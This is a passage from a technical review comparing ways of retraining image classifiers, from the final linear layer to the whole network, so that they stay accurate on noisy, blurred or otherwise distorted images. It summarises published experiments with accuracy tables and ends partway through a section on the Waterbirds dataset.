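The same researchers retrained the first three layers of AlexNet on 50,000 distorted ImageNet pictures, about 4% of the training set. Its error on distorted images fell from 53.1% to 47.7%, while its error on clean images stayed at 42.9%, so retraining closed roughly half the gap. They did not fine-tune the whole network on ImageNet for comparison. The noise was very weak, at most a fifth as strong as the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, so blur probably caused most of the errors.

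*Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (2015) froze the fully connected layers and trained the convolutional ones. The training set contained ten noisy copies of each picture, with noise standard deviations from 1 to 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale. At a standard deviation of 40, twice the strongest noise in training, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 83.7% for one CIFAR-10 network and from 30.1% to 85.0% for another. These figures count only images that the networks classified correctly without noise. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two points for both networks.

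The study also found that after noise training, the first layer's filters let through a narrower range of spatial frequencies, so less of the noise reached the later layers. Smoothing the pictures with a fixed filter worked less well than noise training. It raised the first network's accuracy under the strongest noise to only 65.3%, and it reduced accuracy on almost clean pictures from 99.7% to 90.7%.

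Bianchi, Vendra and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning*, divided the network more finely. They ranked the filters in each layer by how much a distortion changed their output, then retrained only the most affected quarter. The classifier of their CIFAR-10 network stayed fixed. With few distorted training images, this worked better than retraining every filter in the same layers. With many images, or with severe distortion, retraining every filter worked better. Blur and noise mostly affected the same filters. In the first layer, 6 of the 8 most affected filters were the same for both distortions in one network, and 19 of 24 in another.

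*Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) is the early study most favourable to head retraining. It trained new final layers on altered digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, both with the old layers frozen and with the whole network learning. Training the whole network gave only "slightly better results overall", so accuracy with the old layers frozen was evidently not far below the 85% that full training reached on noisy CIFAR-10 images.

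The design of the new head may explain this result. On CIFAR-10, it had two hidden layers, of 256 and 512 units, and received the features from every position in the image. It could therefore combine features from neighbouring positions, whereas the linear head of a ResNet-50 receives only an average over all positions. The result is a reason to try a larger head on noisy images, but it can't be used to predict how well a linear head would work.

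### Surgical fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues compared the effects of retraining different parts of a network, using a method they call surgical fine-tuning, which trains one block of consecutive layers and freezes the rest. For CIFAR-10-C they used a ResNet-26, which has three convolutional blocks and a final linear layer. For each of 14 distortions at the highest severity, they trained the network on 1,000 labelled distorted images for 15 epochs. They tried three learning rates, kept the version that did best on held-out distorted images, and tested it on further images with the same distortion.

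The ImageNet-C experiments used a ResNet-50, which has four blocks and a final layer, and covered 15 distortions at the highest severity. Training lasted ten epochs and used 5,000 images, five per class.

| Layers that learn | CIFAR-10-C (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 18.2 |
| All | 79.9 | 50.7 |
| Best single block (the first) | 82.8 | 51.6 |
| All, released gradually from the first layer | 80.5 | 50.7 |
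| All, released gradually from the last layer | 78.8 | 49.8 |
| All, with learning rates set by gradient size | 81.4 | 51.2 |

Retraining the first block alone beat retraining the whole network by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.9 on ImageNet-C. These differences are small compared with the roughly 30 points that either method gained over the untouched network. Starting with the head and then unfreezing earlier layers was the worst order tried, though only by one or two points.

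Retraining the first block gave the best accuracy on both test sets, 82.8% and 51.6%, so the last layer scored lower on each. The size of the gap matters more than the ranking, because retraining the last layer would be an excellent low-compute repair if it reached 78% on CIFAR-10-C but barely worth doing if it reached 58%.

Lee and colleagues' tabulated last-layer accuracies for distorted images come from a different test, in which networks adapted without labels. The method, MEMO, makes 32 altered copies of each test image and adjusts the weights to make the average prediction across the copies more confident. When the weight changes carried over from one image to the next, adapting the first layer raised accuracy on ten CIFAR-10-C distortions from 67.8% to 75.4%, while adapting the last layer left it at 67.8%. On ImageNet-C, with a vision transformer, adapting the first block raised accuracy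 from 46.5% to 49.0%, and adapting the last layer again left it unchanged. Adapting every layer reduced accuracy to 1.8%.

When MEMO updated only the last layer, the results were so close to the starting figures that the predictions can hardly have changed. On ImageNet-C, MEMO made one update per image at a learning rate of 0.00001. It also gives the head no labels to correct a confident mistake. Head retraining normally uses many labelled images and changes the weights much more, so the MEMO results are weak evidence against it.

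Both ResNets contain batch normalisation, which may complicate the results with labels. If its stored statistics kept updating during retraining, those updates would account for some of the gain over the untouched network, whichever block was being retrained.

The last row of the table comes from a way of choosing layers automatically. For each set of weights θ, Lee and colleagues compute the gradient g, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss fastest, and take the ratio

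$$\text{RGN} = \frac{\|g\|_2}{\|\theta\|_2}$$

The relative gradient norm is the size of the gradient for a set of weights divided by the size of the weights themselves. A large value means that the loss is very sensitive to those weights for their size. At each epoch, "Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts" rescales the ratios to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies each set's learning rate by its ratio, so sets with low ratios hardly change. This needs only one training run, whereas finding the best block by trial takes one run per block. Someone planning to retrain a head could first compute the ratios on noisy images. High ratios in the early layers would suggest that the head is the wrong part to change, although nobody seems to have tested the ratios for that purpose.

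### Damaging one block on purpose

With real distortions, nobody knows in advance which layer causes the errors. Lee and colleagues therefore added random noise to the weights of one chosen part of a ResNet-26 trained on clean CIFAR-10. They then retrained one part at a time on undistorted images from the CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives the resulting accuracies in per cent.

| Part retrained | First block damaged | Second block damaged | Third block damaged | Last layer damaged |
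|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Everything | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining only the damaged part brought accuracy back to about 92% in every case. When the first block was damaged, training only a new last layer gave 33.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The last layer could repair more of the damage when the damage was closer to it. Retraining the whole network also worked well, and fell clearly short only when the first block was damaged.

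Retraining the third block made up for a damaged last layer almost completely (92.0%), but retraining the last layer only partly made up for a damaged third block (62.0%). The third block can change its features to suit a faulty layer after it, while the last layer can only use the features it receives. Retraining the first block did not compensate for damage to the last layer in the same way, perhaps because there were too many frozen layers between them.

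This experiment shows that the location of a fault can determine which layers can repair it, but not that image noise behaves like damage to the first block. Noise in the weights is the same for every image, and restoring the original weights would remove it exactly. Neither is true of noise in the images. The 92.5% therefore overstates what retraining early layers can do for noisy images. Evidence that early layers are the right ones to retrain has to come from experiments on distorted images.

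### Hospital images and the choice of optimiser

Lee and colleagues also tested a natural change that affects the whole picture. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, whose equipment and processing make the images look different. The researchers trained a CLIP transformer on images from some of the hospitals, then retrained parts of it on 100 labelled images from another. They did this with two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights, while AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

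| Layers that learn | Accuracy with SGD (%) | Accuracy with AdamW (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 |
| All | 92.3 | 96.4 |
| Embedding layer (the first) | 95.6 | 96.9 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 |

With SGD, the network scored 5.5 points higher after retraining the first layer than after retraining the last. With AdamW, the difference was 0.2 points, too small to mean much given that three runs varied by about 0.1. The earlier training on the other hospitals' images also used different optimisers, and this had the larger effect. Before any retraining, the AdamW network scored 96.2% at the new hospital, more than the SGD network scored after its best retraining, so there was little left for retraining any layer to repair.

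The last layer's large disadvantage under SGD was therefore partly due to how the extractor had been trained. On noisy images, the gap between retraining the head and retraining early layers may likewise be smaller with a better-trained extractor than with an old ResNet.

Retraining later layers also works better than retraining early ones for some changes in the images. On satellite images from a new region, where buildings differ in shape and spacing, retraining the last three blocks of the same kind of transformer worked best with both optimisers.

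### From a few thousand images to a full training set

Lee and colleagues used five training images per class, while ImageNet has about 1,300. On CIFAR-10-C, the advantage of retraining only the first block over fine-tuning the whole network shrank as they added training images, which agrees with what Bianchi and colleagues found for individual filters. With a full training set, fine-tuning the whole network would probably match or outperform retraining only the first block.

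Small training sets also put the head at a disadvantage. In a ResNet-50, the head has about 2 million weights and the first block has about 0.2 million, so with only five images per class, the head can fit accidental details of those images much more easily. In the earlier example, Turgeman and Tirer's formula predicted 96.6% accuracy with 1,300 images per class, but it predicts only about 60% with five. The formula describes a classifier trained from scratch, so it exaggerates the problem for a head that starts from its old weights. It still suggests that a last-layer result from 5,000 images underestimates what the same head could do with a million.

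Another doubt is whether the last layer's learning rates were high enough on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, Lee and colleagues used rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for the last layer, a hundred times higher than those for the other blocks. On ImageNet-C, they used a single set of three rates for every part of the network, the highest of which was 0.001. If the last layer needed higher rates on CIFAR-10-C, it may have needed them on ImageNet-C too. The doubt is not decisive, because they used the Adam optimiser, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update. A few hundred updates at 0.001 can therefore change the last layer considerably.

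The experiments tested each network only on the type and severity of distortion to which it had adapted. This favoured retraining the head, as it did in the work of Ravula and colleagues.

More data would help the head, but Ravula and colleagues' results suggest it would not be enough under strong distortion. They had more than 1,200 training images per class, and a new head on ResNet-101 still trailed full fine-tuning by 25 points at a noise level of σ = 0.3. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that on a large training set, the first block's special advantage should mostly disappear, but retraining only the head should still trail full fine-tuning wherever the distortion has badly disturbed the features.

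### The case for freezing the extractor

Kumar and colleagues give the main argument for leaving the extractor alone. They base it on experiments in which they trained networks on one kind of image, such as sketches, and tested them on kinds kept out of training, such as photographs and paintings. They used six training sets and ten shifted test sets. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, trained and tested on the same distortion.

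| Layers that learn | Average accuracy on images like the training set (%) | Average accuracy on shifted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| All | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head first, then all | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning was more accurate than training only the head on familiar images, but less accurate on shifted ones. One of the largest differences was for a CLIP transformer trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. It correctly classified 70.6% of ImageNet-R when only its head was trained, and 52.4% after full fine-tuning. A lack of data does not explain the lower accuracy on shifted images, because the training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to more than a million. Stopping training early did not remove the difference either, even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy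 on the shifted images.

One proposed explanation is that full fine-tuning changes the features of familiar images more than those of others. On a set of animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved features by an average distance of 0.0188 for images like the training set and 0.0167 for shifted ones. This 13% difference is in the predicted direction but supports the explanation only modestly. Training the head before full fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001, which fits the idea that the extractor changes little when the head is already good.

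The advantage of freezing the extractor disappeared when the test images closely resembled the training images. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, full fine-tuning reached 92.3% and retraining only the head reached 82.7%. The advantage could also disappear with weaker features. When the extractor came from an older version of the same pretraining method, full fine-tuning could do better on shifted images too.

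None of the ten shifts Kumar and colleagues tested was noise or blur. Their argument for freezing the rest of the network applies to test images unlike those in the retraining set. When the retraining and test images have the same distortions, their results favour full fine-tuning over retraining only the head.

### A dispute over when freezing helps

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, tested this argument on more extractors and found that it holds for only some of them. In each run, they took a network that had already learned ImageNet's classes, trained it on one of eight altered or unusual versions of ImageNet (including ImageNet-C), and measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over all eight choices of training set.

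| Extractor | All layers | Head only | Head first, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on ImageNet with strong augmentation | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| Same design, from CLIP training on 2 billion web images | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 |
| ResNet-18 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −4.8 |
| ResNet-50 | −5.2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |

Freezing the extractor prevented almost all of the CLIP transformer's accuracy loss, as Kumar and colleagues would predict. But their two-step remedy, which trains the head first and then the whole network, hardly helped. The two ResNets lost more accuracy when only the head was trained than when every layer was. If their extractors stayed fixed, those losses came entirely from the new head weights. A head can thus become too specialised for its training images even when the features it uses are as good as before.

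The 38-point loss also depends on the training settings. When Hwang and colleagues switched from SGD to AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001, the same CLIP transformer lost only 4.8 points. They identify small training sets as a major cause of the loss, since CLIP models lost the most accuracy when fine-tuned on small parts of ImageNet. This is another reason to be careful about applying small-sample results to a million noisy images.

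In one of their runs, the training set was ImageNet-C, which consists of distorted ImageNet pictures. The transformer trained on ImageNet gained 5.9 points on the other seven sets after full fine-tuning and 3.2 points, a little over half as much, after head retraining. Two of those seven sets, which imitate cartoons and drawings, were made from the same ImageNet validation photographs as ImageNet-C. The networks had already been trained on labelled, distorted versions of those photographs, so some of the gain may come from memorisation. A network can memorise more when every layer is trained, so the comparison may favour full fine-tuning.

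### How much the choice of layer matters

*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) questions whether researchers can identify the right layers to repair at all. An earlier version presented a diagnostic for choosing three of a network's seven groups of layers. The later version tried all 35 possible choices. Their effects on test accuracy ranged from a gain of about 0.2 points to a loss of about 0.2 points, and variation between runs can account for much of a difference that small. The choices that did worst tended to include the final block and the head.

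These were ordinary mistakes on a standard test set, apparently with no distortion, so there was no obvious fault that retraining any one layer could repair. Lee and colleagues found differences of 2.9 and 0.9 points on distorted images, which are well outside that range and several times their standard errors. They also tried retraining every block. Showing that one part of a network is the right one to retrain requires comparing it with all the others, which the 2015 and 2017 studies did not do.

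Observing where a network's behaviour changes cannot replace experiments that retrain one part at a time. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) tracked the probability of the correct class through the layers of transformers fine-tuned on blurred or noisy images. In the middle-to-late layers, the models tuned on the strongest distortions began to give the correct class a higher probability than the other models did. This is compatible with the case for retraining early layers, because each layer's output includes the effects of every change before it. A cleaner signal from the first layers may not visibly affect the class probability until much later in the network.

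Hwang and colleagues found that one feed-forward layer in the sixth block of the CLIP transformers changed much more than its neighbours during fine-tuning, so it seemed a likely cause of the loss of accuracy. When they froze that layer and trained the rest, the average accuracy loss grew from 38.1 points to 50.1.

There is still little evidence on noise for transformers. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) examines whether the best part of a robot-control model to adapt depends on the kind of shift. Its appearance shift combines Gaussian noise with a warm tint, darkened edges and changes of contrast and colour, so the results can't isolate the effect of noise.

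*MoPET* (2026) compared several ways of adapting large extractors to clean medical images, then tested the adapted models on distorted ones. LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to frozen weights, was among the most robust methods. AdaptFormer, which also freezes the original weights but adds small trainable modules, was the least robust, with a median loss of 19.3 points. Full fine-tuning ranked between them overall, but the most robust combination of method and extractor was full fine-tuning of DINOv3, which lost 4.5 points. Freezing the original weights therefore did not by itself protect a model from distortion, and changing all of them did no evident harm to DINOv3, the strongest extractor.

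## Tests on distortions absent from the retraining data

Most of the experiments so far retrained and tested a network on the same distortion. Recent work often does the same. For example, *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* trains a separate extractor for each distortion and tests it only on that one. Images from a camera in daily use have distortions absent from the training set, so it matters whether retraining on noise also helps with blur, fog or compression. Two early studies found almost no benefit on other distortions, while a later one found a good deal. All three trained whole networks, so they don't settle whether retraining only the head would help.

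### Networks that learned only one distortion

In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam fine-tuned VGG-16 on noisy images, blurred images or both, and tested each network at ten strengths of each distortion. The table gives the percentage accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes, averaged over the strengths.

| Fine-tuned on | Noisy images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 52 | 28 |
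| Noise | 77 | 30 |
| Blur | 49 | 67 |
| Noise and blur | 77 | 63 |

Dodge and Karam repeated the test on three other collections of photographs. Across all four, accuracy on the familiar distortion rose by 20 to 39 points, while accuracy on the other changed by −3 to +5 points. The network trained on both distortions stayed within 5 points of each network trained on only one, so one network can handle both if its training data contain both. They chose noise and blur because the two are opposites, with noise adding fine detail to a picture and blur removing it, which makes this a hard test of whether training on one distortion helps with another.

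Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that the benefit of training on one kind of noise may not carry over even to another kind of noise. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "truck", and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on one distortion at a time. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, with all amounts in a range equally likely. The two look much alike to a person. The network trained on uniform noise classified images with that noise better than human observers did, but it did hardly better than guessing (6.25%) on images with salt-and-pepper noise. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise also did hardly better than guessing on images with uniform noise.

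Training on more kinds of distortion did not help. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on every distortion except one of the two types of noise. These networks did well on all eight distortions in their training data but correctly classified only 11 to 14% of images with the excluded noise. A network trained on that noise classified more than 70% correctly.

### Gaussian noise and the rest of ImageNet-C

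Rusak and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise. To exclude gains on the kind of noise used in training, they also averaged its accuracy over the 12 ImageNet-C distortions that are not noise, and this average rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. They trained a second network on speckle noise, which is not among the 15 test distortions. The table shows both networks' accuracy in per cent on the 12 non-noise distortions, ordered by the gain from training on Gaussian noise.

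| Test distortion | Before fine-tuning | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted-glass blur | 27 | 38 | 32 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 49 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 58 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 43 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 36 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | 41 |
| Elastic stretching | 45 | 50 | 47 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 40 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 34 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 |
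| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 41 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 46 |
| Average | 42.3 | 47.1 | 44.6 |

Gaussian noise training improved results on nine of the 12 distortions, left them unchanged on brightness and contrast, and made them slightly worse on fog. A likely reason is that noise hides fine detail, so the network learns to depend on larger shapes. Frosted glass, pixelation and JPEG compression also damage fine detail. Fog and low contrast weaken the difference between large light and dark areas, which the noise-trained network may rely on more than the original did. The experiment did not test this explanation.

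Rusak and colleagues found a similar result with InceptionV3, another convolutional network, whose average over the same 12 distortions rose from 42.0% to 47.4% after fine-tuning. Gains were again among the smallest on brightness (0.4 points), fog (1.4) and contrast (2.3), but the gain on pixelation was only 2.2 points, compared with 10 for ResNet-50.

Noise strength affects how well the gains carry over to other distortions, as the lower score from ImageNet-C's own five strengths showed earlier. A σ of about 0.5 worked best for both ResNet-50 and a small network on MNIST-C, a set of distorted handwritten digits, where accuracy rose from 86.9% to 92.4%. The researchers tuned σ on ImageNet-C itself, so the 12 other distortions were not entirely unseen, but tuning can't explain the 11-point gain on glass blur.

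The results on blur disagree with Dodge and Karam's less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Noise training added about 7 points on average across the four blurs here, while the earlier study found changes of −1 to +5 points. The earlier study also used blur with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels, enough to erase much more than fine detail.

The results on impulse noise conflict more sharply with those of Geirhos and colleagues, because training on one kind of noise evidently can prepare a network for another. ImageNet-C's impulse noise is a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise. Training on Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy on it from 24% to 57%, and training on speckle noise raised it to 49%.

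### Strength, schedule and the mix of training images

Rusak and colleagues' explanation for the conflict, that the earlier study used heavier noise, is only partly convincing. On a mid-grey pixel, salt-and-pepper noise that replaces half of all pixels has a standard deviation of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 has about 0.36 after clipping to the valid range, so the two are about equally strong. The earlier study drew the share of replaced pixels from eight levels between 0 and 95%, with three above 50% and four below. Its uniform noise was harsher because the researchers first turned each picture grey and cut its contrast to 30%, which makes any given noise more than three times as strong relative to the picture.

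Geirhos and colleagues also trained from random weights, and only about one salt-and-pepper image in eight had no noise. A network trained this way can build its filters around one noise pattern, because little in the training favours filters that suit anything else. Gently fine-tuning a good network, with half of the images clean, lets it specialise much less. When Rusak and colleagues trained from scratch on Gaussian noise for 120 epochs, the results were worse than with fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have changed strength, starting weights and the share of clean images one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

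A comparison in the same paper shows that an overall score can be misleading here. Ford and colleagues had trained an InceptionV3 from scratch with noise on every image, drawing σ between 0 and 0.4, and reported only a modest gain on ImageNet-C. Their figures, which Rusak and colleagues reproduce, show accuracy on the 12 non-noise distortions rising from 39.4% to 43.4%. Fine-tuning another network at a fixed σ of 0.4 raised its accuracy on those distortions from 42.0% to 46.9%. These gains of 4.0 and 4.9 points are similar, but on the three noise distortions the InceptionV3 gained 4 points and the fine-tuned network gained 20. Together, mixing noise strengths, training from scratch and leaving out clean images had reduced the gain on noise much more than the gain on other distortions.

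Poor tuning settings can also make it look as if robustness to one distortion doesn't carry over to others. Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, tuned pretrained networks on 500 images with Gaussian noise and tested them on 69 versions of a CIFAR-10 sample, including rotated ones and ones with salt-and-pepper noise. Mean accuracy rose from 85.3% to 89.6% for AlexNet and fell from 88.6% to 82.0% for ResNet-50. But ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 91.2% to 82.4%. The tuning had damaged the network in general, so its low score on other distortions is weak evidence of whether robustness carries over.

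### Measuring how alike two distortions are

"Unseen" is a matter of degree, because a training distortion may closely resemble a test distortion that has a different name. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measure the resemblance with the features of a network trained without the distortions in question. Let φ(x) be the output of its last hidden layer for image x. For a distortion t, they average the change that t makes to the features over a fixed sample of images:

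$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\varphi(t(x)) - \varphi(x)\big]$$

Each distortion becomes one list of numbers, and two distortions are alike if their lists are close. To compare a whole training scheme with a test distortion, they draw many examples a from the scheme, form a set A, and take the distance from the closest one to the average of the test distortion's versions c:

$$d = \min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

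The distance measure uses the closest example rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare cases. In a trial that mixed impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. The distance between the averages grew steadily as that share fell, so it predicted error poorly.

Mintun and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 networks on 512 schemes, one for every subset of nine simple operations such as shifting or rotating the image. For 12 of the 15 test distortions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 means identical rankings. Distance predicted error poorly for brightness. Some of the similarities are easy to see in hindsight. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur, and schemes that included shifts did well on it.

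Such a correlation implies that a method can score well on ImageNet-C by training on similar distortions. To test this, the researchers made 30 new distortions and kept the ten whose features differed most from those of ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same average error on both sets. Every augmentation method they tested reduced error by less on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, than on ImageNet-C. Adding Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images cut error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix, which blends several simple operations, cut it by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on ImageNet-C-bar.

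Rusak and colleagues had also trained a ResNet-50 on noise from a generator trained to make it misclassify images, and this was one of the networks tested. Its error was 9.3 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's on ImageNet-C and 3.8 points lower on the new set. Most of the 3.8 points came from one distortion, a fine-grained noise similar in grain to the training noise, on which error fell from 68.6% to 35.8%. Error on the other nine fell by an average of 0.6 points, but on brown noise, which consists mainly of broad, slow variations, it rose from 37.5% to 41.0%.

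Similarity between the training and test distortions explains the results on fog and contrast well, as it does the weak results on ImageNet-C-bar. It explains less well why training did not transfer between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise, because training on Gaussian noise did help with impulse noise. The harsh training conditions seem to explain that failure better. The similarity measure can also miss relevant similarities, since it rated the fine-grained noise as unlike anything in ImageNet-C even though training on noise helped with it greatly.

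### Does any of this apply to a retrained head?

We have so far found no study that retrains a head over a frozen extractor on one distortion and tests it on another distortion, though one may exist. It is therefore an inference that results from other settings carry over to head retraining.

In the nearest experiment, again by Dodge and Karam, three versions of VGG-16 shared every layer except the last. One last layer was trained for clean images, one for noisy images and one for blurred images, and a small extra network decided how much weight to give each of them for each image. Averaged over noise and blur, accuracy was 58% on Caltech101, a collection of 101 kinds of object, compared with 46% for the network tuned on clean images and 76% for a system of three complete networks. The corresponding figures were 39%, 27% and 49% on a second collection, and 30%, 17% and 43% on a third. Changing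 only the last layers therefore achieved 40 to 55% of the gain from using three complete networks, though some of that may come from combining three outputs. The paper does not report the accuracy of the noise-trained layer on blur or of the blur-trained layer on noise.

The best reason to expect carry-over is that the likeness measure uses the very features that a linear head reads. Suppose retraining used distortion a and the test uses distortion c, with f computed on the frozen extractor. The head's average scores on the two then differ by

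$$W\big(f(a) - f(c)\big), \quad\text{which has length at most}\quad \|W\|\,\|f(a)-f(c)\|$$

where ‖W‖ is the most by which W can stretch any list of features. If a and c are close, a new head that corrects the average shift from one also corrects most of the shift from the other. Mintun and colleagues found a strong correlation between distance and error even when they trained no weights on the distorted images and only updated a network's batch-normalisation statistics. So the rule does not require a network that can rebuild its filters. The weakness of the argument is that it concerns averages, and noise also scatters the features of individual images.

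The earlier two-feature example shows how that scatter can make carry-over good or bad. Retraining on noise moved the head's weights from (25, 8) to (0.25, 4), away from fine detail and towards broad patches of colour. Suppose a new distortion, a blur, removes all class information from the fine-detail feature, so that its average is zero in both classes, and changes nothing else. The clean head is then right 77% of the time and the noise-trained head 98%. If the distortion is instead an uneven tint that adds 4 to the variance of the colour feature and leaves fine detail unchanged, the clean head is right 96% of the time and the noise-trained head only 61%. Retraining therefore helps on new distortions that damage the features the head now relies on less, but hurts on those that damage the features it now depends on.

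A full network can learn to filter noise in its first layers, and this filtering may also help against pixelation or compression. A frozen extractor can't learn it, so the benefit of a new head that carries over to other distortions is probably smaller than the 4.8 points that Rusak and colleagues found. Hwang and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because their ResNets lost more accuracy on other versions of ImageNet when only the head was trained.

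The head's position at the end of the network is also a disadvantage. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how far each feature in a ResNet-18 moves under distortion relative to the change in the image. The share of stable features shrank steadily from the first layers to the last, under both noise and fog. Their repair, which favours stable features, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 34.8% when applied to the first stage, but lowered it to 30.6% when applied at the deepest point. A new head may still work well despite this movement, but it has fewer stable features to rely on when the distortion is unfamiliar.

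A head retrained on Gaussian noise should improve somewhat on speckle and impulse noise, less on JPEG compression and pixelation, and perhaps not at all on fog. Testing this would take little computation. It would require retraining the head once on Gaussian noise alone, then measuring the accuracy of the old and new heads on each of the other 14 ImageNet-C distortions.

### What whole-network methods gain in 2026

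Carrying robustness over to new distortions remains difficult even when every layer can learn. *Suppress and Diversify* changes the first-stage filters during the first epochs of training. Its method compares their outputs on clean and altered images, keeps the steadier half, replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the kept filters, and then holds the stage fixed while the other layers train. For ResNet-50, mCE fell from 76.7 to 72.4 on ImageNet-C but only from 79.4 to 78.2 on ImageNet-C-bar, and clean accuracy dropped from 75.7% to 74.5%. Yang and colleagues used noise and contrast changes to choose the filters, so part of ImageNet-C was not really unseen. Combined with AugMix, the method lowered mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raised it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar.

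In the same paper, a better general training recipe produced a much larger gain on the unfamiliar set. Before any repair, a ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs with varied augmentation, blended images and softened labels had an mCE of 66.1 on ImageNet-C-bar, 13.3 points below the ordinary ResNet-50. The repair lowered this to 65.0. It also lowered the mCE of ConvNeXt-base, a newer and larger convolutional network trained with a similar recipe, from 53.1 to 50.1. Anyone planning to freeze an extractor can benefit from such a recipe by choosing newer weights before retraining the head.

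## Tests on misleading backgrounds, textures and new domains

Head retraining has its strongest results on clear but misleading pictures, such as the birds on unusual backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Overall accuracy can hide failures on these rare pictures, so researchers group the test set by combination of bird and background and report accuracy on the worst group.

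### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their method Deep Feature Reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set in the ordinary way, with no correction for the unequal groups.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the head.
3. Take labelled images that the extractor did not train on. Keep all those in the smallest group and an equally large random selection from each of the others, so that the background no longer predicts the class.
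4. Compute the features of these images, rescale each feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one, and fit a new linear head by logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random selections, and average the ten sets of weights.

With the two classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1, and z for an image's rescaled features, step 4 minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\big) + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

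The second term, ℓ1 regularisation, pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Its strength λ is the only setting that needs tuning. The Waterbirds head has 2,048 features and only about 500 retraining images, so it could easily fit chance patterns in those images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Averaging several fits helped most on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used to test recognition of blond hair, where blond men are rare. One fit reached 85%, and the average of three reached 88.6%.

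Step 3 also works better with new images. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the extractor's own training images, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for new images. According to them, an extractor produces different features for rare images it was trained on than for new images of the same kind, so the head is tested on features unlike those it learned from. Retraining a head on noisy ImageNet usually reuses the extractor's training images and may have the same weakness, though probably a milder one, since the extractor was not trained on the noisy copies.

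### What the extractor learned about birds

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether the extractor had learned to recognise birds at all by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. They tested ResNet-50s trained on four versions of Waterbirds, without retraining any heads. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Backgrounds in training | Original test pictures | Grey backgrounds |
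|---|---|---|
| 95% match the bird (the usual set) | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| All match the bird | 38.4 | 94.0 |
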